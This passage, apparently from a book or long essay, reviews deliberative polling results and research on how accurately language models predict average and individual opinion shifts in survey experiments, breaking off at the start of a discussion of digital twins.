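Deliberative polling surveys people, informs them and surveys them again, so it avoids comparing different kinds of people. In *Considered Opinions* (2002), Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell report on the first such poll, which they held on the topic of crime in Manchester, England, in April 1994.

Interviewers questioned 869 randomly chosen British voters and invited them to a weekend in a good hotel, with expenses paid, 50 pounds and a chance to be on television. Of these, 301 came. They closely resembled the people who stayed home, although they knew somewhat more about law and politics. Before the event, they received a booklet with the main proposals and the arguments on each side. During about eleven hours of sessions, they talked in small groups with trained moderators and put questions to panels of experts, then to politicians from the three main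 parties. At the end, they filled out the same questionnaire again.

On 35 of 52 questions, the average answer changed by more than chance would explain. The table shows some of these changes, on a scale from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly in favor).

| Proposal | Average before | Average after | Share who changed their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send more offenders to prison | 3.68 | 3.19 | 65% |
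| Stiffer sentences in general | 4.18 | 3.79 | 53% |
| Right to silence in police questioning | 2.81 | 3.19 | 60% |
| Firmer discipline in schools | 4.28 | 4.44 | 42% |
| Death penalty for some crimes | 3.80 | 3.79 | 42% |
| End the presumption of innocence | 2.66 | 2.64 | 55% |

Participants became less punitive, though they were still not lenient on crime. They also put more emphasis on the rights of suspects and on what parents and schools teach children. Many had learned relevant facts. For example, the share who knew that Britain had the largest prison population in Western Europe rose from 50 to 80 percent.

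Luskin and colleagues interpret the last column as evidence that many individuals changed their minds even when the average stayed the same. Some probably did, but the event had no control group that answered twice, so the column includes both real changes and the usual noise in repeated answers. Without such a group, outside influences, such as news about crime during those weeks, also can't be ruled out as causes of changes in the averages. Several later deliberative polls have reduced this problem by interviewing a separate random sample at about the time the participants finished.

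*America in One Room* (2019) brought 500 American voters to a resort in Dallas for three days of briefings and debate on issues in the coming presidential election. *Are voters influenced by the results of a consensus conference* reports that support for reducing the number of refugees allowed to resettle in the country fell from 37 to 22 percent. That shift is larger than most single facts have produced. But deliberation doesn't always soften views on immigration. Smets and Isernia compared participants in EuroPolis, a European deliberative poll, with a control group and found that discussing immigration seemed to strengthen the views people were already inclined to hold.

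### Reading, listening and going along with the group

A deliberative poll changes many things at once. Participants read, listen to experts, hear from strangers, chat in the bar and know that they may appear on television. If they change their minds because others at their table seem to lean one way, that change doesn't count as idealization.

Luskin and colleagues looked for signs of conformity in the 20 small groups. When people conform, their group should become more uniform and move further in the direction it already leaned. Across 100 combinations of group and issue, covering five broad issues, opinion within the group became more uniform in 53 and the group's average moved further from the average of all participants in 51, which is about what chance would produce.

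They then tested whether the people who knew the most at the end had changed the most. On four of the five issues they had, by about 7 to 10 percent of the scale more for someone with a perfect score than for someone with no right answers. For the question of giving the police more power, the fitted equation (for someone who started at their group's average) is roughly:

$$\text{change in support} = -0.001 - 0.100 \times \text{final knowledge score}$$

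On a scale from 0 to 1, a participant with no right answers would hardly have moved, and one with a perfect score would have moved down by 0.1. One would expect this if learning caused the shift.

But the analysis compares people who know more with people who know less, so the objection to the regression method applies here too. Participants with high scores may be the kind of people who respond to a good argument. Education didn't predict who changed, which slightly weakens the objection. Luskin and colleagues used the final quiz score rather than the improvement because someone who starts with a perfect score can't improve it, however much they learn.

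On the fifth issue, the social causes of crime, opinion changed clearly, but knowledge made no difference. Participants had told stories of well-off people who commit crimes and poor people who don't, and a quiz about prisons wouldn't measure the effect of those stories. Experts who defended suspects' rights had also asked participants to imagine being falsely accused. This changes what participants imagine more than what they know, so a model that predicts responses to facts might miss its effect.

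*Citizen participation in a deliberative poll* (2007) reports a less encouraging result from a different poll, a 2002 event on a bill of rights. In surveys taken before and after the event, none of three factors predicted changes in attitude: exposure to information, fair treatment, or identification with the role of participant. Since none of these was assigned at random, the study doesn't prove that information had no effect, just as the Manchester analysis doesn't prove that it had one. To separate the effects of reading and discussion, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to receive only the booklet and others to receive the booklet and an invitation.

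### Two methods on the same people

Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, used the regression method and deliberative polling on the same respondents, so differences between samples cannot explain any disagreement between the two estimates.

The two methods gave broadly similar results. Both indicated that knowledge strongly affects individuals' preferences across a range of prominent policy areas, but that these effects tend to cancel out, so collective opinion usually changes only modestly. On a significant minority of issues, though, collective opinion shifted substantially in both cases. Sturgis concludes that the agreement gives "some simultaneous support" to both approaches.

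Agreement between the regression estimates and deliberative polls is better evidence than either method provides alone, because their main weaknesses differ. The regression may attribute to knowledge opinions that well-informed people hold for other reasons. A deliberative poll informs its participants, but social pressure or persuasive speakers may also change their opinions. These errors would be unlikely to produce similar results on many issues.

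The agreement is easier to achieve on issues where little changes. Suppose the regression and the poll both find 2-point shifts on eight issues but agree on the direction for only four of them, and both find the same 12-point shift on two more. If the poll's figures are correct, the regression's average error over all ten issues is 1.6 points, compared with 4 for the no-change baseline. Its whole advantage comes from the two large shifts, and on the other eight issues it does no better than the baseline. As with single facts, a predictor's value depends on whether it gets the large shifts right.

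We should also expect the two methods to differ because the regression estimates opinion at a perfect knowledge score, while a weekend of deliberation raises scores only part of the way. In Manchester, the average score on legal questions rose from 53 to 71 percent, which closed about 39 percent of the distance to a perfect score. If opinions shift in proportion to these scores, a correct estimate for full knowledge should be about 2.6 times as large as the shift over the weekend. Under that assumption, if the estimate and the shift were the same size, either the regression estimate was too small or the weekend changed opinions in ways the quiz didn't measure.

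Luskin and colleagues suggest that someone who answers all seven of their questions correctly might still know only 10 percent, or 1 percent, of everything there is to know about the subject. Agreement between the methods therefore supports an estimate of what people would think if they were much better informed, but it can't show that they would keep those opinions if they learned the rest.

A language model asked for a voter's informed opinion may work much like the regression. It was trained on a great deal of writing by well-informed people of many backgrounds, and it could answer with what such people typically write. Its answers might match a deliberative poll fairly well on average. But the voter's own opinion after learning the same facts could still differ, because those people may have held their views for reasons she doesn't share.

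## How well language models predict average shifts

Randomized experiments are a stricter test of language models than surveys that compare well-informed and poorly informed people, because random assignment keeps other differences between the groups from causing the shift. In one large test, GPT-4 ranked the effects of several hundred treatments about as well as human forecasters, but predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones.

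### Seventy survey experiments

Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt and colleagues published this test in *Nature* in July 2026. They collected 70 survey experiments from the United States, with 119,330 participants and 469 effects. All the experiments used nationally representative samples, and the researchers who ran them had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only favorable results.

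The simulation worked much like the one for the woman in Ohio. According to *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, an article in the German newspaper taz, GPT-4 received each study's design and answer scales, along with profiles of invented participants. Each profile gave the person's age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and general outlook. GPT-4 then estimated how that person would respond, and the researchers compared the average simulated answers across conditions.

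The predicted effects correlated strongly with the measured ones. An earlier version, the 2024 preprint *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reports a correlation of 0.85 on a slightly different archive of 476 effects and 105,165 participants. (A correlation of 1 means that the measured effects lie on a rising straight line when plotted against the predictions, and 0 means no linear relationship.)

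The researchers also compared GPT-4 with people who forecast the same results. In the preprint, GPT-4 equaled or surpassed them. In the published version, the researchers conclude more modestly that its accuracy was similar to that of pooled human forecasts. Pooling makes the human forecasts more accurate because averaging cancels some individual errors. Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology, notes that combining the model's predictions with the human forecasts was more accurate than either alone, so GPT-4 and the human forecasters probably make partly different mistakes.

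GPT-4's predictions correlated less strongly with the results in a second archive of 15 megastudies with 606 effects. A megastudy tests many treatments on the same outcome, for example twenty text messages that encourage people to get a flu shot. The correlations were still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

Part of the decline may come from the test and not from the model. Treatments with the same goal often have similar effects, so chance accounts for more of the differences between the measured results. If the true effects have a standard deviation of $\sigma_\tau$ and the sampling errors one of $\sigma_e$, even a perfect model can expect a correlation of only:

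$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_\tau^2}{\sigma_\tau^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

The limit on the correlation is 0.96 when true effects vary by 10 points and sampling errors by 3, and 0.71 when both vary by 2. The experts faced the same limit, so comparing GPT-4 with them is more informative than the correlation itself. However, predicting which of ten facts about a health program would change people's minds most is much like predicting the results of a megastudy, where GPT-4's record is weaker.

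### Whether GPT-4 had already read the results

A language model's training data may include reports of an experiment, a problem researchers call training-data contamination. If GPT-4 had been trained on a newspaper report that a message raised support by 8 points, a correct prediction of that shift would show only that it had memorized the report.

Many of the 70 studies had not been published or posted when GPT-4's training data ended, so Ashokkumar and colleagues could look at those studies separately. The correlation remained high, at 0.90 in the preprint. If GPT-4's success had depended on remembering results, it should have done clearly worse on these studies. The slightly higher figure doesn't mean that GPT-4 predicts unfamiliar studies better, since the two figures cover different sets of experiments.

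This check can't exclude the influence of what GPT-4 learned from similar experiments. A model trained on reports of a hundred experiments on attitudes to welfare can use them to predict the next one. That is a legitimate way to predict, and a human expert would do the same, but it makes the result weaker evidence of how well GPT-4 can predict the effects of kinds of information that researchers have never tested.

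OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and several generations of stronger models have followed. The *Nature* study also tested some prominent open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found high correlations for them. An earlier comparison shows how much one generation can matter. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) asked two models to forecast the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation with the measured effects was 0.07 for GPT-3.5 and 0.89 for GPT-4, compared with 0.87 for 119 human experts.

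A newer model can't improve much on a correlation of 0.89, so any large gains would have to come on harder problems, such as ranking similar treatments or predicting effect sizes accurately. The 70 experiments are also a less reliable test for newer models than they were for GPT-4, because the archive is now public and a newer model's training data may include information about any of the studies in it. A clean test needs experiments whose results appear after the model's training data end.

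### How a model can rank effects correctly and get their size wrong

Let $x_k$ be the predicted effect of treatment $k$ and $y_k$ the measured one. The correlation between them is:

$$r = \frac{\sum_k (x_k - \bar{x})(y_k - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_k (x_k - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k (y_k - \bar{y})^2}}$$

Doubling every prediction leaves the correlation unchanged, because it doubles both the numerator and the denominator of the correlation formula. Suppose that three facts raise support for a policy by 2, 5 and 12 points, and a model predicts 4, 10 and 24. The correlation between the predicted and measured effects is 1, but the model's errors are 2, 5 and 12 points, the same as those of a baseline that predicts no change.

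GPT-4 made a similar error, predicting effects around twice as large as the real ones, according to Bickley. Human forecasters also overestimated the effects, according to taz.

If a model overestimates consistently, researchers can correct it by multiplying all its predictions by one number, the scale factor. The choice that minimizes the squared errors is:

$$s = \frac{\sum_k x_k y_k}{\sum_k x_k^2}$$

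In the example, this gives 346/692 = 0.5, which makes all three predictions correct. The preprint's scale factor is 0.56, and applying it reduced the typical error from 10.9 to 5.3 percentage points. In the invented foreign-aid experiment, the model predicted a shift of −25 points and the measured shift was −18. Multiplying the prediction by 0.56 gives −14, so the error falls from 7 points to 4.

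It would help to know how the no-change baseline does on the same effects. A rough estimate is possible if the typical error is a root-mean-square error, the predictions account for $r^2$ of the variance and the effects average about zero. The typical size of an effect, which is also the baseline's error, would then be:

$$\frac{5.3}{\sqrt{1 - 0.85^2}} \approx 10 \text{ points}$$

The scale factor and the two errors give a second estimate of about 13 points. On either estimate, the scaled predictions have about half the baseline's error or less. The unscaled predictions could be slightly worse than the baseline or modestly better.

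A scale factor corrects a general tendency, so it can make an accurate prediction less accurate. If a model correctly predicted the 36-point rise in support for a higher estate tax, scaling would reduce its prediction to 20 points. Researchers also need human results to estimate the factor, and a factor estimated from this archive may be wrong for other kinds of experiments.

### Why the predictions may be too large

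One possible reason is that many participants in online surveys skim the treatment, while GPT-4 processes every word. If this is the main cause, the model's prediction may still be a good guide to how participants would respond if they all took in the information.

In the earlier example, only 60 percent of the informed group believed the aid figure. The believers moved by −30 points, but the measured shift was −18. Participants who skim the information can dilute a shift in the same way. A model that predicts −30 would be wrong about the experiment but could be right about the one-step idealization. Scaling the prediction down to −18 would improve the model's score but make the prediction a worse estimate of how the fact affects someone who learns it.

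Inattention is only one possible explanation. Human forecasters overestimate shifts too, and GPT-4 may have learned to do the same from human writing. Researchers could compare the two explanations by estimating a separate scale factor for experiments in which nearly everyone passed a comprehension check. If inattention causes the overestimates, that factor should be close to 1.

### Differences between groups

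According to Bickley, GPT-4 performed broadly well across demographic groups, although it was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. But Hewitt and colleagues found only weak correlations when they asked whether GPT-4 could predict how an effect would differ from one group to another. A model can do well on the first test and fail the second, as in this invented example:

| Fact | Democrats' shift | Republicans' shift | Prediction for both |
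|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 10 | 12 | 11 |
| D | 14 | 12 | 13 |

The model predicts well which facts produce larger shifts, with a correlation of 0.98 between its predictions and the Democrats' shifts and 0.97 for the Republicans'. But it predicts no difference between the parties, although Republicans move 2 points more on A and C and Democrats move 2 points more on B and D.

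A model like this would give two people with very different outlooks almost the same forecast. That hardly matters to a researcher who wants to know how the whole public would react, but it does matter for a full-information theory, which is about what a particular person would want.

GPT-4 has had similar difficulty with combinations of causes. *The AI interviewer* cites a study in which Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to replicate 154 psychology experiments. The model recovered 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions. A model with this weakness could easily miss a joint effect like that of the kidney screening and the cure on the woman's support for the health program.

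### Predicting influence and predicting idealization

Some treatments in the *Nature* archive gave people information, but others worked through framing, priming or salience. In a framing experiment, researchers describe the same facts in different words. They might tell some participants that 90 percent of patients survive an operation and others that 10 percent die. A salience treatment makes one consideration stand out, perhaps by mentioning it just before the question.

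The overall correlation doesn't show how well GPT-4 predicts the effects of information alone. Suppose half the treatments in an archive provide facts, with effects that have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the other half use framing and similar techniques, with effects that have a standard deviation of 10. In each half, the model's predictions vary as much as the effects do. Their correlation with the measured effects is 0.9 for the framing treatments and zero for the facts. If the average effect and the average prediction are the same in both halves, the correlation over the whole archive is:

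$$r = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9 \times 10^2 + 0.5 \times 0}{0.5 \times 10^2 + 0.5 \times 3^2} = \frac{45}{54.5} \approx 0.83$$

The model would look nearly as good as GPT-4 did, even though it could not predict which facts matter. There is no particular reason to think GPT-4 is this lopsided. But anyone who uses its record as evidence about informed preferences needs the correlation, the scale factor and the comparison with the no-change baseline for the information treatments alone.

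A model could perfectly predict the effects of every kind of treatment and still fail to predict idealized preferences. A person who knows that 90 percent of patients survive also knows that 10 percent die, so her informed preference shouldn't depend on which version she reads. If the wording shifts people's answers by 8 points, a model that predicts 8 is right about their behavior, but the correct prediction of how their preferences would change if they were better informed would be zero.

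The estate tax experiment raises a milder form of the same problem. A model could correctly predict that the slide with the mansion increases support by 18 points more than the four dry sentences, but that prediction would not show how much of the difference counts as idealization.

Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media content likely to make people less willing to get a COVID vaccine, because they were concerned that someone could use the model to choose the most harmful posts. Predicting the effect of a misleading post takes much the same skill as predicting the effect of a true one, and both count equally toward an accuracy score.

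Predicting framing effects can still be useful. A researcher can run the simulation with a dozen wordings of the same true fact and see how much the predicted shift varies. If it stays near 10 points across wordings, the fact itself is probably responsible. If it ranges from 0 to 25, the wording matters a lot, and the researcher shouldn't treat any single prediction as a step toward an informed preference. Someone must still decide which features of a message count as content, and the model's record in predicting survey answers doesn't show that it can make that judgment.

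### Realistic answers can come with inaccurate effects

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found that the resemblance between simulated answers and real people's answers is generally a poor guide to whether a simulation predicts effects accurately. Researchers who use simulations often rely on this resemblance because they have no experiment to compare them with.

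Li and Ji used an experiment on climate change with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Each participant received one of 11 treatments or none. Some treatments gave information, such as a message about the scientific consensus, while others asked people to do something, such as write a letter to future generations. The experiment measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action, using a task that participants could work through to have up to eight trees planted. Li and Ji put all three measures on a scale from 0 to 100.

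They then simulated each participant with three small models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. The prompt listed the participant's country, age, gender, education, household appliances, politics and estimate of how many climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. For people in a treatment group, it also included the treatment text. For comparison, Li and Ji ran two simple regressions on the same characteristics.

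| Method | Average error on a person's answer | Average error on a treatment's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 24.3 to 26.1 points | 8.7 to 9.4 points |
| Simple regressions | 23.0 to 23.7 points | 4.3 to 4.4 points |

The language models predicted individual answers almost as accurately as the regressions did, but their errors on the effects were 2.1 times as large. Similar accuracy on answers can therefore go with very different accuracy on effects. The regressions had the advantage of learning from real participants' answers, so the comparison doesn't show that regression is the better tool when no such data exist.

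The real difference may be even larger. Li and Ji compared effects country by country, with an average of only about 80 people in each group. If answers within a country have a standard deviation of 25 points, even a perfect prediction would miss the measured effect by about 3 points by chance. Much of the regressions' error could therefore be noise in the human results.

The foreign-aid example helps to explain how the two kinds of accuracy come apart. In that experiment, 60 percent of the control group and 42 percent of the informed group answered "too much". One model predicts 55 and 50 percent, so it misses the two levels by 5 and 8 points. Another predicts 75 and 57 percent and misses both by 15. The first model is more realistic, but it predicts a shift of −5, while the second gets the shift of −18 exactly right. Writing $m$ for the model's average and $Y$ for the human one, the error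 in the shift is the difference between the errors in the two groups:

$$\big(m_{\text{informed}} - Y_{\text{informed}}\big) - \big(m_{\text{control}} - Y_{\text{control}}\big)$$

Large errors cancel if they are the same in both groups, and small ones add up if they go in opposite directions.

### Choosing a prompt for its realism

Li and Ji also imitated a researcher who has no experimental results and wants to choose the best prompt. They compared several prompting methods only by how closely the simulated answers for people in the control group matched the real ones. The method with the closest match gave the model six examples of similar people from the same country and their actual answers. For a simulated person in a treatment group, the examples came from people who had received the same treatment.

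This made individual answers more accurate for all three models but made the effect estimates worse in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For the action outcome, Gemini's average error rose from 16.4 to 36.7 points and Claude's from 8.4 to 44.2. A researcher who chose the prompt for its realism would have had no warning that it made the effect estimates worse.

In a second method, the model first worked out the person's environmental values, beliefs and sense of obligation, then predicted the answers. This had a mixed effect on realism but improved the effect estimates in eight of the nine combinations. It reduced the average error to between 5.4 and 5.8 points, which is still more than the regressions' error.

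Li and Ji attribute some of the errors to how the models connect attitudes and actions. Among real participants, belief in climate change had a correlation of only 0.11 with effort spent planting trees. In GPT-4o-mini's simulations, the correlation was 0.39 with the ordinary prompt and 0.75 with the prompt that called for reasoning from values. The models seem to overstate how likely people who care are to act. In the estate tax experiment, too, people's opinions moved much more than their willingness to act. Yet the prompt that exaggerated the connection most also gave the best estimates of effects, so correcting the exaggeration may not improve the estimates. When Li and Ji added to the prompt that attitudes and actions are only loosely connected, predictions of action improved for some treatments and got worse for others.

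The models' predictions of attitudes did depend on what a message said. When Li and Ji rewrote the message about scientific consensus to argue the opposite, GPT-4o-mini's overestimate of the message's effect on belief fell by 4.5 points. Its predictions of action did not respond consistently to such changes. This is somewhat encouraging for forecasts of informed preferences, which are closer to attitudes than to actions.

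Li and Ji repeated the main comparison on two more climate experiments. The experiment by Većkalov and colleagues, which comes closest to testing information alone, gave 14,837 people in 27 countries messages about the scientific consensus. Again, greater realism did not consistently mean more accurate predictions of effects. About 54 percent of the variation in the models' effect errors was between countries, so a good result in one country is weak evidence that a model will do well in another.

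These results are compatible with the study in *Nature*. Li and Ji mainly measured errors in size, without applying a scale factor, and GPT-4's unscaled errors were large too. They also used small models and studied only climate change, so a current frontier model might do considerably better. But their main point would also apply to a stronger model, because two answers can each be realistic while the difference between them is wrong.

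### Training models on past experiments

Most of these models learned about human behavior from general text. Researchers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples of the task. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 social science experiments and trained models to predict them.

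They then tested the models on studies left out of the training. Their best model, built from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, made predictions that were 36 percent closer to the distribution of human answers than the original Qwen model's. It also outperformed GPT-4o by 15 percent. The gain was larger, at 71 percent, when the model had trained on some of a study's conditions and predicted others. Researchers studying the effects of information could therefore test a few facts about a health program on real people, fine-tune a model on their answers and use it to predict the effects of other facts about the same program.

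However, these percentages measure how well the model matches the distribution of answers in each condition, which is a form of realism. By Li and Ji's argument, better matching doesn't ensure better estimates of effects. If a fine-tuned model is 2 points too high in the informed group and 2 points too low in the control group, its predicted shift is off by 4 points, which is more than the whole effect of the inequality presentation on support for a higher minimum wage. The same models could be scored on shifts, which would test more directly whether they can predict idealization.

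van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, study ways to use a model's predictions together with human answers instead of replacing them. In the simplest version, the model predicts the shift for a large number of profiles, and a smaller human experiment measures how far off the model is:

$$\widehat{\text{ATE}} = \widehat{\text{ATE}}_{\text{model, large}} + \left(\widehat{\text{ATE}}_{\text{human, small}} - \widehat{\text{ATE}}_{\text{model, small}}\right)$$

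Say the model predicts an average shift of −25 points for 10,000 profiles. For the 400 people in the human experiment, it predicts −24, but the measured shift is −18. Adding this 6-point difference to −25 gives a combined estimate of −19. The human data correct the model's overestimate, and the model makes the result more precise if it is good at predicting how the participants' answers differ. The correction works only if some people have read the fact and answered the question.

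## How well language models predict one person's shift

An informed preference belongs to a particular person. A model may correctly predict that a fact raises average support for a health program by 10 points and still be wrong about how it changes one person's support. Language models can predict many of a person's stable opinions if they have enough information about that person. There is much less evidence that they can predict how a fact or an argument will change those opinions.

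### Predicting an opinion and predicting a change

Suppose 100 people rate the health program from 1 to 5, read a fact about it and rate it again. Eighty keep their rating, 15 raise it by a point and 5 lower it by a point. The no-change baseline copies everyone's first rating, so it predicts 80 of the final ratings correctly and its average error is 0.2 points. If the first ratings have a standard deviation of 1.3 and the shifts are unrelated to them, the copied ratings also correlate at about 0.95 with the final ones. A model that made the same predictions would look excellent on these measures, even though it missed all 20 shifts.

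Another model correctly predicts the moves of 10 of the 20 people who changed their rating, but it also predicts a one-point move for 15 of the 80 who didn't. It is right about 75 of the 100 people and has an average error of 0.25 points, so it does worse than the baseline on both measures. But of the 25 people it predicted would move, 10 did. That rate of 40 percent is twice the rate for the whole group, so the model's predictions, unlike the baseline's, contain some information about who changes their mind.

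A test of individual prediction therefore has to compare predicted changes with measured changes, as well as final opinions with final opinions. The measured changes are also noisy. In the earlier example of repeated answers, only about 40 percent of their variance was real. Even a model that knew everyone's true shift could then expect a correlation with the measured changes of only:

$$\sqrt{0.40} \approx 0.63$$

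### A simulation for each participant

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested predictions about individuals directly in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They asked 391 people in the United Kingdom to rate statements about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. The scale had five steps, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". On each topic, participants then read three comments from a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their views, rated the statement again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. This produced 1,173 pairs of ratings.

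Six language models simulated every participant. The prompt gave the person's real first answer, familiarity with the topic, demographics and results on a short personality test, along with the same three comments. The model had to supply the second answer and the ranking.

| Model | Average difference (human minus model) | Average individual error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.02 points | 0.64 points |
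| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 points | 0.68 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 points | 0.73 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.06 points | 0.74 points |
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.01 points | 0.82 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.12 points | 0.90 points |

Only Llama showed a statistically significant average bias. GPT-5-Mini had the smallest average difference because its errors in opposite directions canceled out, but its individual error was the second largest. A small average difference therefore does not show that a model predicts individuals well.

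For comparison, the no-change baseline, which copies each person's first answer, would have an average error equal to the average size of people's changes. The sizes of those changes had a standard deviation of 0.87 points. If 60 percent of answers stayed the same and most of the rest moved by one point, that standard deviation is consistent with an average change of about 0.6 points, and the baseline would have beaten all six models. If only 45 percent stayed the same, the average change would be about 0.8 points, and four of the models would have beaten the baseline, but the best model's error would be only about a fifth smaller than the baseline's.

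People tended to keep their opinions, whereas the models changed their answers more often but by smaller amounts. This makes the models' predictions for individuals less accurate. For example, if one person in three moves by 3 points and the others don't move, a model that predicts a 1-point shift for everyone matches the average shift but is wrong about every person. Its average error is 1.33 points, compared with 1 point for a baseline that predicts no change. Pohl and colleagues suggest that models may report a change because the prompt mentions that one is possible, though they didn't test this.

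The human answers have limits too. Every participant read comments, so there was no control group to show how many answers would have changed anyway. The comments were unverified Reddit posts, and participants learned afterward that some might be false. The study therefore tests whether models can predict how people respond to arguments, and a person's response to a false argument doesn't count as a step toward an informed preference.

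### Which arguments convince which people

The models did no better than chance at predicting which comments a participant would find convincing. Pohl and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation. For $N_c$ pairs of comments that the person and the model put in the same order, and $N_d$ pairs that they put in opposite orders, it is:

$$\tau = \frac{N_c - N_d}{N_c + N_d}$$

The six averages ranged from −0.04 to 0.02. A value of 0.02 means that the model ordered a pair of comments the way the person did 51 percent of the time. People's rankings varied so widely that some put first what others put last, but each model tended to favor the same comments no matter whom it was simulating. These results provide no evidence that the models could predict which reasons would appeal to whom. The rankings also don't directly show what changed anyone's opinion, because a person can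 find a comment convincing and still not change her mind.

In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used the same forum, where posters publicly mark any reply that changed their view. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair responded to the same post, but only one had changed the poster's view, so always predicting no change gave no advantage. Eight models read the post and a single reply, played the part of the poster and judged whether the reply had changed the poster's view.

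Exactly half of the replies had succeeded, so a model that always answered "no change" would be wrong 50 percent of the time. The eight models were wrong 41 to 46 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 had the lowest error rate. The models agreed with one another considerably more than with the people they were simulating, so averaging their answers probably wouldn't help much.

Some of the differences matter more than others for idealization. Posters were somewhat more likely to change their view when a reply used assertive words such as "certainly", and the models did not respond to this. A confident tone isn't information, so a forecast of someone's informed preference should ignore it. Posters were also more likely to be convinced by replies that shared few words with their post, which suggests new content, while the models leaned toward replies that stayed close to the post. This second difference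 is more worrying because idealization largely consists of learning things one had not considered.

### What demographics and personality add

Pohl and colleagues also removed the demographic details, the personality results or both from the prompts of three models. This had no consistent effect on the average difference between simulated and human answers. With the full profile, GPT-5-Mini's average difference was 0.011 points, and with neither kind of information it was −0.005. An average difference can't show a small gain in individual accuracy, but there was little accuracy to gain, because demographics and personality hardly predicted which human participants would change their answer. Their first answer, the topic and their familiarity with it were much better predictors.

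Some models responded to traits that made no noticeable difference in people. For instance, the change in Claude Opus 4.6's and Qwen3-32B's answers varied with the participant's agreeableness score, and the change in GPT-5.2's answers varied with ethnicity and qualifications.

The wording of the statement also affected some models. Half of the participants saw each statement in a negated form. After reading the comments, Gemini's simulated participants lowered their support for a universal basic income by an average of 0.54 points when the statement favored the policy, but by only 0.05 points when it opposed the policy. Real participants lowered theirs by similar amounts under both wordings, 0.43 and 0.36 points.

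A person's first answer predicts her change partly because the response scale has limits. Someone who starts at "strongly agree" can only stay there or move down. A rule that moves every extreme answer toward the middle would therefore predict some real changes without using the comments. A model meant to predict how people respond to information should beat both this rule and the no-change baseline.

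### When the model also supplies the starting opinion

In the main test, the models were given each participant's real first answer. In a further run, they guessed it from the rest of the profile, then updated that guess after reading the comments. All six models guessed too few strong opinions among the first answers. All six then produced second answers that differed significantly from the human ones on average, including the five that had shown no significant bias when they started from real answers.

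Part of this failure comes from errors in the models' estimates of people's initial opinions. If a model's estimate of someone's initial opinion is a point too high and it predicts her shift perfectly, its estimate of her final opinion will still be a point too high. So the run shows that the models couldn't infer people's opinions from these profiles, but it doesn't show how much worse their predicted shifts became.

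Pohl and colleagues use the result to warn about "simulation drift" in simulations with many rounds. Each round starts from the opinions that the previous round produced, so even a simulation that begins with real answers can move away from what people would think. They expect this drift from their results but did not measure it, because they tested only one update. The warning applies directly to simulated idealization, in which only the first step can start from a real person's answer. How quickly errors build up depends on how each step changes the errors carried over from the previous one.

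Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE*, compared simulated multi-round discussions with real ones. They put 2,788 Americans into groups of four to discuss one of 107 topics. Each participant chatted with the other three in turn and gave a private opinion before and after. Language models then played the participants. They started from the participants' real first opinions, but in the main version of the test they mostly responded to messages from other models. Opinions converged much more strongly in the simulated groups than in the human ones. Fine-tuning the models on real discussions reduced this excess convergence, but the models' opinions still didn't change the way people's did.

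### The size of an effect and whom it affects

A newer model can predict average effects well but still predict individual responses poorly. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) used an experiment in which 522 Americans rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. A randomly chosen group saw each headline with an AI-generated label, such as "Inaccurate" or "Somewhat Accurate". Three models produced a rating for every participant and headline, based on the person's politics and, where available, other demographic details.

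Hoq and Weninger measured effects with partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of variation in ratings that a factor accounts for after setting aside the other factors. They used it to measure the labels' overall effect and moderation, which is how much that effect differed among liberals, moderates and conservatives.

| Source of the ratings | Effect of the labels | Moderation by politics |
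|---|---|---|
| People | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.002 | Negligible |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.168 | 0.011 |

For two groups of equal size, 0.003 corresponds to a shift of about 0.11 standard deviations and 0.168 to a shift of about 0.9. Llama, a very small model, therefore exaggerated the effect about eightfold. Gemma underestimated the effect but greatly overestimated how much it depended on politics. GPT-5.2 came close on the overall effect. All three models correctly predicted that the labels would raise ratings on average, so a test of direction alone would not have distinguished between them.

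GPT-5.2 also predicted fairly well which headlines and labels produced larger shifts in each political group, with a correlation of 0.86 over 63 combinations. But these are all group averages, which don't show how the labels changed any one person's ratings. When GPT-5.2 predicted individual answers in the study by Pohl and colleagues, it missed by 0.73 points on a five-point scale.

### Models built from a person's own answers

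A short profile may contain too little information about the person. Some researchers therefore build digital twins, models that are given a large amount of data about one real person and answer in that person's place. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) used twins built from more than 500 answers per person, on topics including personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences. They invited the same people to 19 new studies and compared 164 outcomes with the twins' answers. In the table, accuracy is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale, and the correlation measures how well the predictions distinguish one person from another.

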